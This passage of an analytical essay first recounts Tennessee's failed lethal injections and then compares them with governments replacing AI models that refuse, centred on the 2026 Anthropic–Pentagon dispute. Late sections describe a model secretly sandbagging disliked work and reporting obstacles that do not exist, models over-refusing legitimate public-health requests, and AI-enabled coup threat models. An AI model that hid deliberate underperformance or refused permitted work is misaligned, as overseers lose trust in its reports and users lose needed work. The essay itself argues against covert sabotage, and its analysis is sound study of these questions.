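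Stanton blamed an "absence of adequate expertise, guidance, and counsel". Professional codes against giving such advice may partly explain that absence, but sending a pharmacy the instructions does not require a medical degree.

Documents released with the review also showed how officials had looked for drugs after several manufacturers objected. The Associated Press' *Report shines new light on execution secrecy in Tennessee* quotes a 2017 text message in which an official suggested "acquiring it through a veterinarian". The state fired two senior corrections officials in January 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the state's lawyers later had to admit in court that two people who oversaw the drugs had falsely sworn that the drugs were being tested properly.

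### Rehearsals without a needle

Tennessee announced a new protocol on 27 December 2024 and executed three men under it in 2025, beginning with Smith. The new protocol replaced three drugs with five grams of pentobarbital and is 44 pages long, down from 106. NewsChannel 5 found it less detailed than earlier versions about what staff should do when they can't insert an IV line.

The execution team rehearses every month, but the new protocol has an exception: "No IV is inserted into the person playing the role of the inmate." The rehearsals therefore leave out IV insertion, the step that most often goes wrong. The old protocol had no such exception, according to the Nashville Scene.

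The protocol requires training in intravenous access from a "qualified third party". Court files contain certificates from a four-hour workshop, with the names blacked out. Michaela Almgren, a pharmacist who gave an expert opinion for the prisoners challenging the protocol, wrote in March 2026 that the workshop was not enough to make anyone proficient. It might be enough as a refresher for a paramedic who inserts IV lines every day, but outsiders can't tell whether the team includes such a paramedic.

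The IV team must have at least two members, who may be doctors, nurses, paramedics, military corpsmen or "other certified or licensed personnel". Rebecca Weintraub, a Harvard physician who also gave an opinion for the prisoners, could not tell from the protocol who checks that they are qualified or what "qualified" means. The qualities the state looks for include an "ability to maintain confidentiality".

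If the team fails, the doctor on site has to place a central line. Pike's complaint, filed four months before the attempt to execute Carruthers, alleged that the state had neither the staff nor the equipment to do this and could not get them.

### Byron Black's defibrillator

Byron Black, sentenced to death for killing his girlfriend and her two young daughters, had an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm fails. His lawyers expected it to shock him repeatedly as the pentobarbital took effect. In July 2025 a judge ordered the state to take him to a hospital on the morning of his execution so doctors could switch the device off. The state appealed and disputed that the drug would set off any shocks. The Associated Press' *Tennessee contests disabling an inmate's heart device at a hospital* reports that the state's lawyers also said the trip would cause "chaos".

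The order did not stand, and the authorities refused to have the device switched off. It is also unclear whether a clinician would have agreed to do it, and the AMA's rule doesn't clearly allow or forbid it. Doctors routinely switch off defibrillators for dying patients to spare them pointless shocks, and the AMA allows a doctor to relieve a prisoner's suffering before an execution. But the device is meant to keep the heart going, so switching it off might also help the state stop the heart, which would count as participation.

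The Tennessee Supreme Court (2025) turned down Black's third request for a stay on 1 August. Four days later the state executed him with the defibrillator still working. During the injection he said he was "hurting so bad", and he died about ten minutes after it began, according to the Associated Press' *Tennessee executes man without deactivating implanted defibrillator* (2025).

His words don't prove that the device shocked him. The Justice Department's January 2025 review, which led Merrick Garland to withdraw the federal protocol, had warned that injecting pentobarbital can itself be extremely painful, especially if the drug leaks out of the vein. Black's autopsy also found fluid in his lungs. Pike's complaint says that his heart kept beating for at least two minutes after he was pronounced dead. The evidence is an electrocardiogram, which can show electrical activity in a heart that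 is no longer pumping, so the doctor may have been right.

### The attempt on Tony Carruthers

Tennessee planned to execute Tony Carruthers at 10 a.m. on 21 May 2026. He was convicted of a triple murder in Memphis in 1994 and says he is innocent. The governor's office published the state's account that afternoon in *Gov. Lee Grants Temporary Reprieve for Tony Von Carruthers* (2026). According to the statement, medical staff "quickly established" a primary IV line but couldn't find a vein for the backup. They then tried to insert a central line, as the protocol provides, and the state called off the execution when that failed. Governor Lee gave Carruthers a one-year reprieve.

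Maria DeLiberato, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, took notes in the chamber and published an account in the *New York Times*. The Death Penalty Information Center summarises her account. The team tried needle after needle in Carruthers's arms, hands and feet and in the jugular vein in his neck. After about half an hour a doctor came in, took over and decided on a central line. DeLiberato objected to the warden, who ignored her. The doctor asked whether "the patient" was allergic to lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then injected some. When he pressed into Carruthers's chest, Carruthers cried out.

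The doctor tried to insert a line twice in Carruthers's chest and once in his shoulder, according to WPLN News, a Nashville public radio station. Nearly 90 minutes after the team started, the warden took a phone call in the chamber and told everyone that the governor had stopped the execution. The Washington Examiner's *'Botched' lethal injection earns Tennessee death row inmate reprieve* (2026) reported that staff removed the lines at 11:52 a.m. Carruthers's lawyers say the team punctured him more than a dozen times.

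The two versions give the same order of events, but the state's leaves out how many times the team tried, how long it took and how Carruthers reacted. DeLiberato opposes the death penalty and was trying to save her client's life, so she had a reason to stress his pain, but the state has the records it could use to correct her.

According to the state, the team had an intravenous line that could have delivered the drug, and the execution stopped only because the protocol required a second one. A state that wanted fewer failed executions could drop the backup requirement, but prisoners would then have no second line if the first failed.

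### Who may watch

No reporter could check either version, because Tennessee does not let the press watch the team insert the lines. News organisations had sued the Riverbend prison's warden over this in 2025. State law entitles certain witnesses to be "present at the carrying out of the death sentence", and the two sides disagree about when the carrying out begins.

In its *Response to Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2025), the state argued that neither the statute nor the Constitution gave reporters such extensive access, and that they had waited nearly two decades to complain. A judge ruled for the news organisations. In February 2026 the state asked for an urgent review of that ruling, citing Carruthers's approaching execution. It argued that the preparations are not part of carrying out the sentence. Nobody injected any drug into Carruthers, so on the state's reading, witnesses would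 have had no right to see anything that happened to him that morning.

### What Mark Fowler had said under oath

Within hours of the attempt, Carruthers's lawyers filed a federal lawsuit that named the doctor as Mark Fowler. Fowler had given a deposition in 2025 in the prisoners' challenge to the protocol. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, he testified that he had last placed a central line around 2013, when he worked in an emergency room. He said he had placed "a dozen or more" in his career, and that in one case the guide wire had ended up in the patient's carotid, the neck artery the operator is supposed to avoid. He also said he had no hospital privileges, meaning no hospital had authorised him to treat patients there.

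Fowler's lack of hospital privileges means that no hospital had recently checked whether he could place a central line. It is not evidence that he is a bad doctor, since a doctor who works outside hospitals may not need privileges. The state had about a year's notice, possibly more, of what he could and couldn't do, because its lawyers were defending the lawsuit in which he testified.

Fowler told NBC News that he takes part in executions to reduce suffering and that "No one wants Carruthers to suffer." Carlo Musso in Georgia gave much the same reason. It is a good reason when a doctor can do the job better than whoever would replace him, but nobody else at Carruthers's execution was waiting to try a central line. If Fowler had declined, the team would probably have had to stop half an hour into its search, without putting needles in Carruthers's chest.

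Tennessee therefore failed even with a doctor taking part. Amy Harwell, one of Carruthers's lawyers, blamed the profession's ethics for keeping most clinicians away and the corrections department for relying on "incompetent, unethical, and unqualified" ones. Her point about ethics fits the adverse selection that other states' teams had suggested, and Fowler is an example in one respect, having no hospital privileges to lose. But nobody outside the department knows how many doctors it asked, or whether it turned down anyone better. The department could at least have required recent practice from the person responsible for the hardest step.

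The lawsuit asks the court to forbid a second attempt through a vein unless the person placing any central line is qualified, licensed and currently authorised to do so by a medical facility. That would exclude Fowler and limit the state to doctors with hospital posts, who have the most to lose by taking part. Like the orders that stopped executions in California and Missouri in 2006, such an order would set a standard that the state may be unable to meet.

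### Doctors and Republicans write to the governor

Sweeney reported that dozens of Tennessee clinicians responded to the attempt to execute Carruthers by telling Lee that health workers should not help with executions. If every clinician in the state refused, Tennessee would lose both its doctor and the people who insert its IV lines. But the letter could not bind anyone, and the state needed very few people willing to take part.

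Tennessee adopted the AMA's code, subject to state law, so its medical board has stronger grounds than most to discipline a doctor who takes part in an execution. No complaint against Fowler had become public by early December 2026.

Nine Republican state senators also wrote to Lee, on 25 June. They support the death penalty, but they asked for an independent review and for public information about the execution team so that outsiders could verify its readiness, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Christa Pike* (2026). The senators wanted a more competent team, whereas the clinicians wanted no clinicians on it. Publishing the team's qualifications might have served both groups, since it would have exposed weak members and perhaps deterred good ones from taking part.

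Lee refused to change anything. On 7 July he said that the team had followed the protocol and that the problem was finding a vein. This was probably true, but the protocol is a weak safeguard because it allows a doctor 13 years out of practice to try a central line.

### The warnings about Christa Pike's veins

Pike, who is 50, was 18 when she killed Colleen Slemmer in 1995. She is the only woman on Tennessee's death row. She has small veins, and prison staff often used a butterfly needle (a short, thin needle with plastic wings) to draw her blood. She also has an abnormally high platelet count, which the anaesthesiologist Joel Zivot said could cause dangerous bleeding.

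In June 2026 her lawyers asked for a hearing on whether the protocol was constitutional for someone in her condition. The Supreme Court requires prisoners to name an alternative, so their *Motion to Appoint Special Master* proposed that the state either use a 23-gauge butterfly needle or a central line, or hang her. The lawyers also objected that the protocol included no plan for medical care or resuscitation if the execution failed.

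At the hearing in August, they argued that the state would probably use Fowler again and that he would probably fail again, WPLN News reported. This was hard to reconcile with their own suggestion of a central line, which probably only a doctor could place. The state replied that Carruthers's case was irrelevant. Citing successful blood draws, it also argued that Pike's veins were reliably accessible, and that it had neither the equipment nor the legal authority to hang anyone, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2026).

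The blood draws were weak evidence that a line would stay in place while staff pushed 100 millilitres of a harsh drug through it.

### Two doses on 30 September

Lee denied Pike clemency on 28 September, and the state took her to the execution chamber two days later. Her attorney alleged in a court filing that, before anyone injected the drug, the IV team failed several times to get working lines into her arms and warned that some of her veins might have "blown", or ruptured. PBS News' *IV team warned Christa Pike's vein might have 'blown' during failed execution* (2026) reported the allegation on 22 October.

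The first five-gram dose did not kill Christa Pike. The staff gave her a second, as the protocol provides, but she was still alive and snoring loudly (Andone and Levenson, 2026, *Christa Pike survived her execution. What happened?*). The curtain closed at 8:16 p.m. A doctor normally comes out then to certify death, but the witnesses instead listened to her ragged breathing over a loudspeaker until 8:53 (Sweeney, 2026, *911 recordings show why ambulance was delayed after Pike's failed execution*). Pike's lawyers say they still don't know whether anyone treated her during that time.

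A prison official called for an ambulance for Christa Pike and said that staff had given ten grams of pentobarbital and that "the person is not yet deceased." NewsChannel 5's *Christa Pike 911 call reveals delays, confusion in getting ambulance to prison* (2026) reported that the official did not know the security code that would have verified the call. Dispatchers wondered whether it was a prank, and when they phoned the prison to check, another worker told them, "We didn't call anybody." The Associated Press' *911 recordings reveal confusion, delayed EMS response after failed Tenn. execution* (2026) found that ambulance crews waited about half an hour to get in. At 9:53, about an hour and a half after the curtain closed, an ambulance was taking Pike to hospital.

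Tennessee had no ambulance standing by in 2026, despite written warnings from Pike's lawyers. Oklahoma had been just as unprepared to revive Clayton Lockett in 2014.

She was in critical condition for several days. By 6 October she had regained consciousness, and on 10 October her lawyers said she was back in prison. *Tennessee Reviews Lethal Injection Process After Botched Execution* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported that she was the first person in the modern era of the American death penalty to receive the drugs and survive. The others who survived attempted lethal injections, including Romell Broom and Thomas Creech, had not been given any of the drugs.

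### Why she survived

The drug most likely leaked into the flesh of Christa Pike's arms. Her lawyers say the execution attempt left her arms swollen, burned and blistered, according to Focal News' *Christa Pike's attorneys seek emergency hearing, medical exam after failed execution* (2026). Pentobarbital is alkaline enough to damage tissue outside a vein, so a leak would explain both the injuries and her survival. This account comes from lawyers who are suing the state, but hospital records should be able to confirm the injuries.

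The drug may also have been too weak, because pentobarbital loses strength as it ages or if it is stored badly, but weakness alone would not explain the blisters. Both problems could have occurred, and nobody has yet publicly established the cause.

If the filing about blown veins is accurate, people in the room had reason to doubt the IV lines before the first dose. Requiring two lines helps only if the staff can tell whether they work, and a second dose has to go through a working line to help.

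Blakinger (2026) argues in the ProPublica article *Why Tennessee's Botched Death Row Execution Could Happen Anywhere* that Pike's survival was unprecedented, but that failures like the ones behind it are common and death row prisoners are getting older and sicker. Pike's execution was the third in Tennessee to go wrong in 14 months, counting Black's.

### The state tries to keep the drug from Pike's lawyers

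On 7 October a Nashville judge, I'Ashea Myles, ordered the state to preserve all evidence from the attempt, and Pike's lawyers got permission to inspect the leftover pentobarbital and take samples. On 6 November Jonathan Skrmetti, the state's attorney general, asked the court to withdraw that permission. He argued that the labels could reveal the supplier, whose name state law keeps secret, according to Focal News' *Tennessee AG moves to block Christa Pike's lawyers* (2026). Pike's lawyers replied that they wanted to know only whether the drug had expired or been stored or handled badly.

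The state also warned that its supplier might stop selling to it and that it was unlikely to find another, WPLN News reported. That fear is plausible, because Tennessee has paid nearly $1.2 million for execution drugs since January 2023, in two payments of $525,000 and $650,000, which suggests that sellers are scarce.

But the state could cover the label and hand over a sample, much as Georgia's Supreme Court had suggested for a prisoner with a strong case. A prisoner who has survived two doses has an especially strong one. According to WPLN News, Tennessee had already used its secrecy law to withhold expiry dates and test results from Harold Nichols, whom it executed in December 2025, on the theory that even these could help identify the seller. Withholding this information to protect suppliers also keeps prisoners from finding out whether the drug works.

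### After the second failure

Lee paused executions for the rest of 2026, including Gary Sutton's, which the state Supreme Court had set for 3 December. This was the second time a failure in another prisoner's case had delayed Sutton's execution. He had been due to die in October 2022, as the Tennessee Supreme Court's *State of Tennessee vs. Gary Wayne Sutton* records, until Lee stopped executions over the untested drugs.

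A judge has since let the prisoners challenging the protocol rewrite their complaint to include what went wrong at each execution under it. In June, a judge refused a request from Carruthers's lawyers to have an independent doctor examine him. Pike's lawyers have asked a federal court for a similar examination. PBS News' *Christa Pike's attorneys say she is being kept in isolation* (2026) reported that her lawyers also say the prison has kept her in isolation since the attempt, and that they planned to ask a federal judge on 1 December to let her mix with other women.

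Carruthers's reprieve expires in May 2027, after Lee leaves office, so Lee will not decide whether Tennessee tries again. Governor-elect Marsha Blackburn has chosen Josh Smith, a former deputy director of the federal Bureau of Prisons, to run the corrections department.

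## 2025 to 2026: replacing an AI system that refuses

When a doctor or drug maker refused to help with an execution, the state usually found somebody else. An organisation can likewise replace an AI system that refuses a request. A model such as Anthropic's Claude answers written requests and can carry out long computer tasks by itself. Its developer, the company that trains it, teaches it to refuse some requests and may also forbid certain uses in its contract with the deployer, the firm or agency that uses the model. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop two such contractual prohibitions. Anthropic refused, and by October the department had replaced Claude.

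### How a deployer replaces a model

The quickest substitute is another developer's model. Many firms use several models through one cloud service, so if one model declines a request, they can send it to another. Switching takes longer if staff have built software around a particular model, or if an agency must test each model for security before using it.

A deployer can also keep using an older model that refuses less, which is easy if it holds its own copy. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was running on the Defense Department's systems. The department approves each new model before using it, so it could have rejected a stricter one and kept using the older model.

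Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run these open-weight models, and the developer can't see how they are used or take them back. People can also alter them to refuse less. Open-weight models tend to be some months behind the best models whose weights companies don't publish, so they are good substitutes only for work that doesn't need the newest abilities.

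Sometimes the same developer supplies a version adapted to the customer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. It had already made a version for defence and intelligence agencies, Claude Gov. OpenAI and xAI now have military versions too, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*.

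If no model will do the work, the deployer can go back to people, who are slower, cost more, and can each refuse as well. This would put the deployer roughly where it was before AI, provided it still employs people who know how to do the job.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In July 2025 the department made agreements with the AI developers Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Its model, Claude, was already running inside Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence.

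Anthropic had loosened its rules for the department to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn the department asked for a clause letting it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

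Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin,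 who later heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department and others had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months while the department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

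The refusal came from Anthropic, not from Claude. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see what the department asked the model to do. Lundbeck was in a similar position when it made buyers of its pentobarbital promise not to pass the drug on for executions. A supplier in this position depends on its customer's honesty, and classified work can hide a breach much as secrecy statutes hid where a prison got its drugs.

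### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI would also run its own safety filters.

These terms sound close to what Anthropic wanted, but OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to existing law and policy, which the government can change. Michael had objected to Anthropic's terms because they would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published. He was writing about a rival that had just taken over his company's customer, but the difference in the terms is real.

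Some employees of OpenAI and Google, the substitutes for Anthropic, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a federal appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed in a personal capacity, and there is no sign that the brief slowed their employers down.

### What the courts decided

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the department had designated the company under two different statutes, so it had to challenge the designations in two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

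In California, Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

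The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the second designation, made under a 2018 law, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Katsas thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI. He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

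On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation keeps Claude out of the department's systems.

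None of this litigation could have made the department resume using Claude. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic's lawyer agreed, telling the appeals court in May that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

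### Seven months to replace Claude

The department took hours to sign another supplier but much longer to remove Claude, because the military and its contractors had built it into so many systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September, two weeks after the President's six-month deadline, that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. Maven had switched months earlier. The department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 5 October, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

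Officials say they lost nothing by replacing Anthropic's AI. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to say so, since Michael had run the failed negotiation and Sankar's company sells Maven to the department.

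Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's models were harder to replace. Hegseth himself had said in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model that it offered to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it, only weeks after the designation. The substitutes seem to have been good enough for analysing intelligence, but the government apparently didn't want to give up Anthropic's models for cybersecurity, at least that spring.

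Michael thought the department's real mistake had been to depend on any single model, since the best developer changes from month to month. By the start of September, the department was offering ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini to 3 million military and civilian staff, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Using several models is sensible when the product changes so quickly, but it also means that the next developer to refuse something will be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

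### Refusal by many hands

Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The January 2026 version gives a reason for refusing that goes beyond the harm in any single request. People trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed "many hands", such as soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, and their attempts failed if enough of those people refused. AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to act as one of the many hands and refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic makes the request.

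The Soviet coup of August 1991 is an example of this check. Its leaders nominally had the support of the army and the secret police, but commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines in more detail the danger that a leader who no longer needs human staff will no longer need their consent. It describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state or company could openly build a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that person. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover. The paper recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that outsiders check for hidden loyalties.

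In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should serve their users but refuse to break the law. A human employee who gets an illegal order has reasons to refuse, including conscience and fear of prison, but an AI system trained only to be loyal, which they call an "AI henchman", has neither.

This would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, since the department was asking only for lawful uses. Amodei complained that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology, so obeying it was not enough. In its constitution, Anthropic likewise wants Claude to remember that laws may fail to anticipate powerful AI or may change for the worse. O'Keefe and colleagues' rule is easier to defend in a democracy, because legislators decide what the AI must refuse. Anthropic's approach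 can also protect against harms that are legal, but a private company decides which ones.

### One willing doctor and thousands of soldiers

The medical bodies' bans did not stop lethal injection, but refusal is more likely to stop a coup because a coup needs far more people. A lethal injection takes a handful of staff and at most one or two doctors, so the state can carry on even if 99 per cent of the profession refuses. A coup needs thousands of people to cooperate at the same time, and it may well fail if a quarter of them stay at home.

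AI would make a coup more like an execution, in that one willing supplier would be enough, just as one willing doctor was. Someone with a capable model that complies can run thousands of copies of it without having to persuade each one.

All copies of a model also tend to refuse the same things, because they have the same weights. Chance and the wording of a request cause some variation, but much less than there is among people. A model's reliable refusal is therefore stronger than a human one, because a warden refused by one doctor can ask another, while someone who asks a second copy of a model will usually get the same answer. But if someone finds a wording that gets one copy to comply, it will probably work on all of them.

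The United States has hundreds of thousands of practising doctors, but only a few companies make the most capable AI models. The Defense Department's July 2025 list had four companies, and three remained once Anthropic was gone.

### Three suppliers or three hundred

The more suppliers a deployer can ask, the more likely it is to find one that agrees. Suppose each supplier refuses a particular task with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* refuse is then 0.95ⁿ. With 3 suppliers, this is about 86 per cent. With 300, it is about one in five million, so the deployer is practically certain to find one that agrees. For 300 suppliers to be as likely as 3 to all refuse, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.9995.

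Suppliers do not decide independently. They may share a professional code, a law or a fear of the same penalty. Suppose that half the time a shared rule makes every supplier refuse, and that otherwise each refuses independently with probability 0.9. Each supplier still refuses 95 per cent of the time overall, but if there are many suppliers, the chance that they all refuse is much higher than if they decided independently.

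| Suppliers | All refuse, deciding independently | All refuse, with a shared rule half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 86% |
| 30 | 21% | 52% |
| 300 | about 1 in 5 million | 50% |

In this example, a shared rule makes almost no difference with three suppliers, but with 300 a general refusal is impossible without one. Codes of ethics therefore matter much more to doctors than they might to a handful of AI companies. When Missouri wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists in 2006, none accepted. If each had refused independently with probability 0.95, the chance of that would have been about one in four million. Perhaps far fewer than one in twenty were willing, but if so, a shared code and a warning from the president of their society are a likely reason.

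A small group of suppliers can unite more easily, but it is also easier to frighten into complying. After February 2026 every AI developer knew that if it refused the Defense Department, it could lose much more than one contract. If that lowered each remaining supplier's probability of refusing from 0.95 to 0.5, the chance that all three would refuse would fall from 86 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

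The calculation also assumes that only the top developers matter. Each open-weight model adds a supplier that can't effectively refuse, and one such supplier brings the chance of a general refusal close to zero. Having few suppliers therefore protects only against tasks that need the most capable models. As open-weight models improve, more tasks will fall outside that protection.

### A substitute that is nearly as good

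Doctors such as Carlo Musso took part in executions partly because they thought someone less skilled might replace them if they refused. An AI company that believes its model is safer than its rivals' might likewise accept military work it dislikes, to keep the work from going to a less safe model.

The argument is weaker if the substitute is nearly as good. If ChatGPT does Maven's work about as well as Claude did, Anthropic's refusal didn't harm anyone by leaving the work to a worse model, but it probably prevented little either. Anthropic can still say that it kept its own model out of uses it thought wrong. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's thought experiment, would have said the same about himself if he had turned down the job at the weapons laboratory.

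Refusal also has less effect when a good substitute is available. Creech survived in Idaho because nobody there could do what a skilled doctor might have done. But a deployer that loses the best AI model loses little if the second-best can do nearly everything the best one can.

Delay may therefore be the most that a single developer can impose. Seven months would be a long delay in an emergency, since a coup may be over in three days, but the department had Claude throughout. Anthropic had to keep supplying it during the changeover and could not have switched it off on the department's systems anyway. Michael Morales's anaesthesiologists were able to stop his execution by walking out three hours before it was due to begin. A developer that has already handed over a working copy has no such option, so in a crisis any refusal has to come from the model itself.

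### Refusing openly and working badly in secret

A model that doesn't do what its user wants may not admit it. For example, a defence agency might ask a model to write software for a surveillance project when the model's training has made it averse to such work. The model could decline and explain why, or it could accept the job, hand over weak code and report obstacles that don't exist. In the second case, the agency might blame the poor result on the difficulty of the task.

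An agency that suspected a model of holding back could give it programming tasks of equal difficulty, describe half of them as surveillance work and the rest as something harmless, and compare the scores. A large gap would suggest that the suspicion was right. But someone has to suspect the problem first, and a user with only one job to do has nothing to compare it with.

A model that secretly does poor work is harder to replace than one that openly refuses, because the deployer may not know that anything is wrong. After an open refusal, the deployer can try another model the same afternoon. Someone who cared only about stopping a harmful project might therefore prefer a model that secretly spoils it.

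It is a bad idea for an AI model to secretly do poor work on a task it objects to. If the model has misjudged the task, the user can't see the mistake and never gets the chance to explain, and people come to doubt the model's honest work as well. In an execution, a doctor who refuses to place an intravenous line may stop the procedure, while one who pretends to cooperate and places it badly may leave the prisoner awake and in pain. Anthropic's constitution likewise allows Claude to decline as a conscientious objector, but asks it to be open about declining and not to hand over weaker work while pretending to do its best.

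The possibility of hidden poor work is also relevant to the lawsuits. The Defense Department argued that Anthropic might one day supply a "poisoned" update. Lin found no evidence for that and noted that the department could test each model before using it. She was right about the evidence, but testing would be less effective against a model that worked badly only on certain tasks, because the testers would have to think to include those tasks. The risk would also apply to other companies' models, since the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

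### When the refusal is wrong

Refusal is often not a good thing, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. In 2025, Claude refused prompts from public health officials who were not trying to seize power. A model can misread a request, and its developer may have trained it too cautiously or with poor judgement. In those cases, being able to switch to another model protects the people who depend on the work.

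A deeper objection concerns whether Anthropic, which nobody elected, should get to refuse. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to phone them in real time for exceptions to the two prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other say in operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the case, made a more measured complaint. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a vital system, the military can't be sure it can rely on the system.

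The objection gets stronger as the number of suppliers falls. Thousands of soldiers who refuse an order are spread across a whole society, and no one person can direct them. Three companies that always refused together would give a few executives a veto over the government, which is the kind of concentrated power the many-hands argument is supposed to prevent.

One reply is that a refusal deprives the government only of one supplier's help, since it can still act through its own staff or pass a law. O'Keefe and colleagues' approach answers more of the objection, because if models refuse only what the law forbids, the public can change the rules through its legislators. But this approach gives no protection against a government that has already changed the law to suit itself. Developers can also publish in advance what their models will refuse and why, so that customers know what they are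 buying and others can challenge those choices.

Easy replacement is a safeguard against mistaken refusals, but it defeats correct ones just as well. A general who wants to fire on protesters can switch models as quickly as a scientist whose harmless question about a virus was refused. Slower replacement gives courts, journalists and legislators some time to work out whether the refusal was right. In the Anthropic case they had seven months, and two courts examined the government's reasons in public. But if a model mistakenly refuses in the middle of a war, people could die during the same delay, so no single speed suits every case.

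Replacing a supplier that refuses is easier to defend than punishing it. Lin left the department free to buy elsewhere, but objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In its request for a rehearing, it warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A penalty on that scale also affects companies that haven't refused yet. If the government only replaces a supplier, the next one is still free to refuse.
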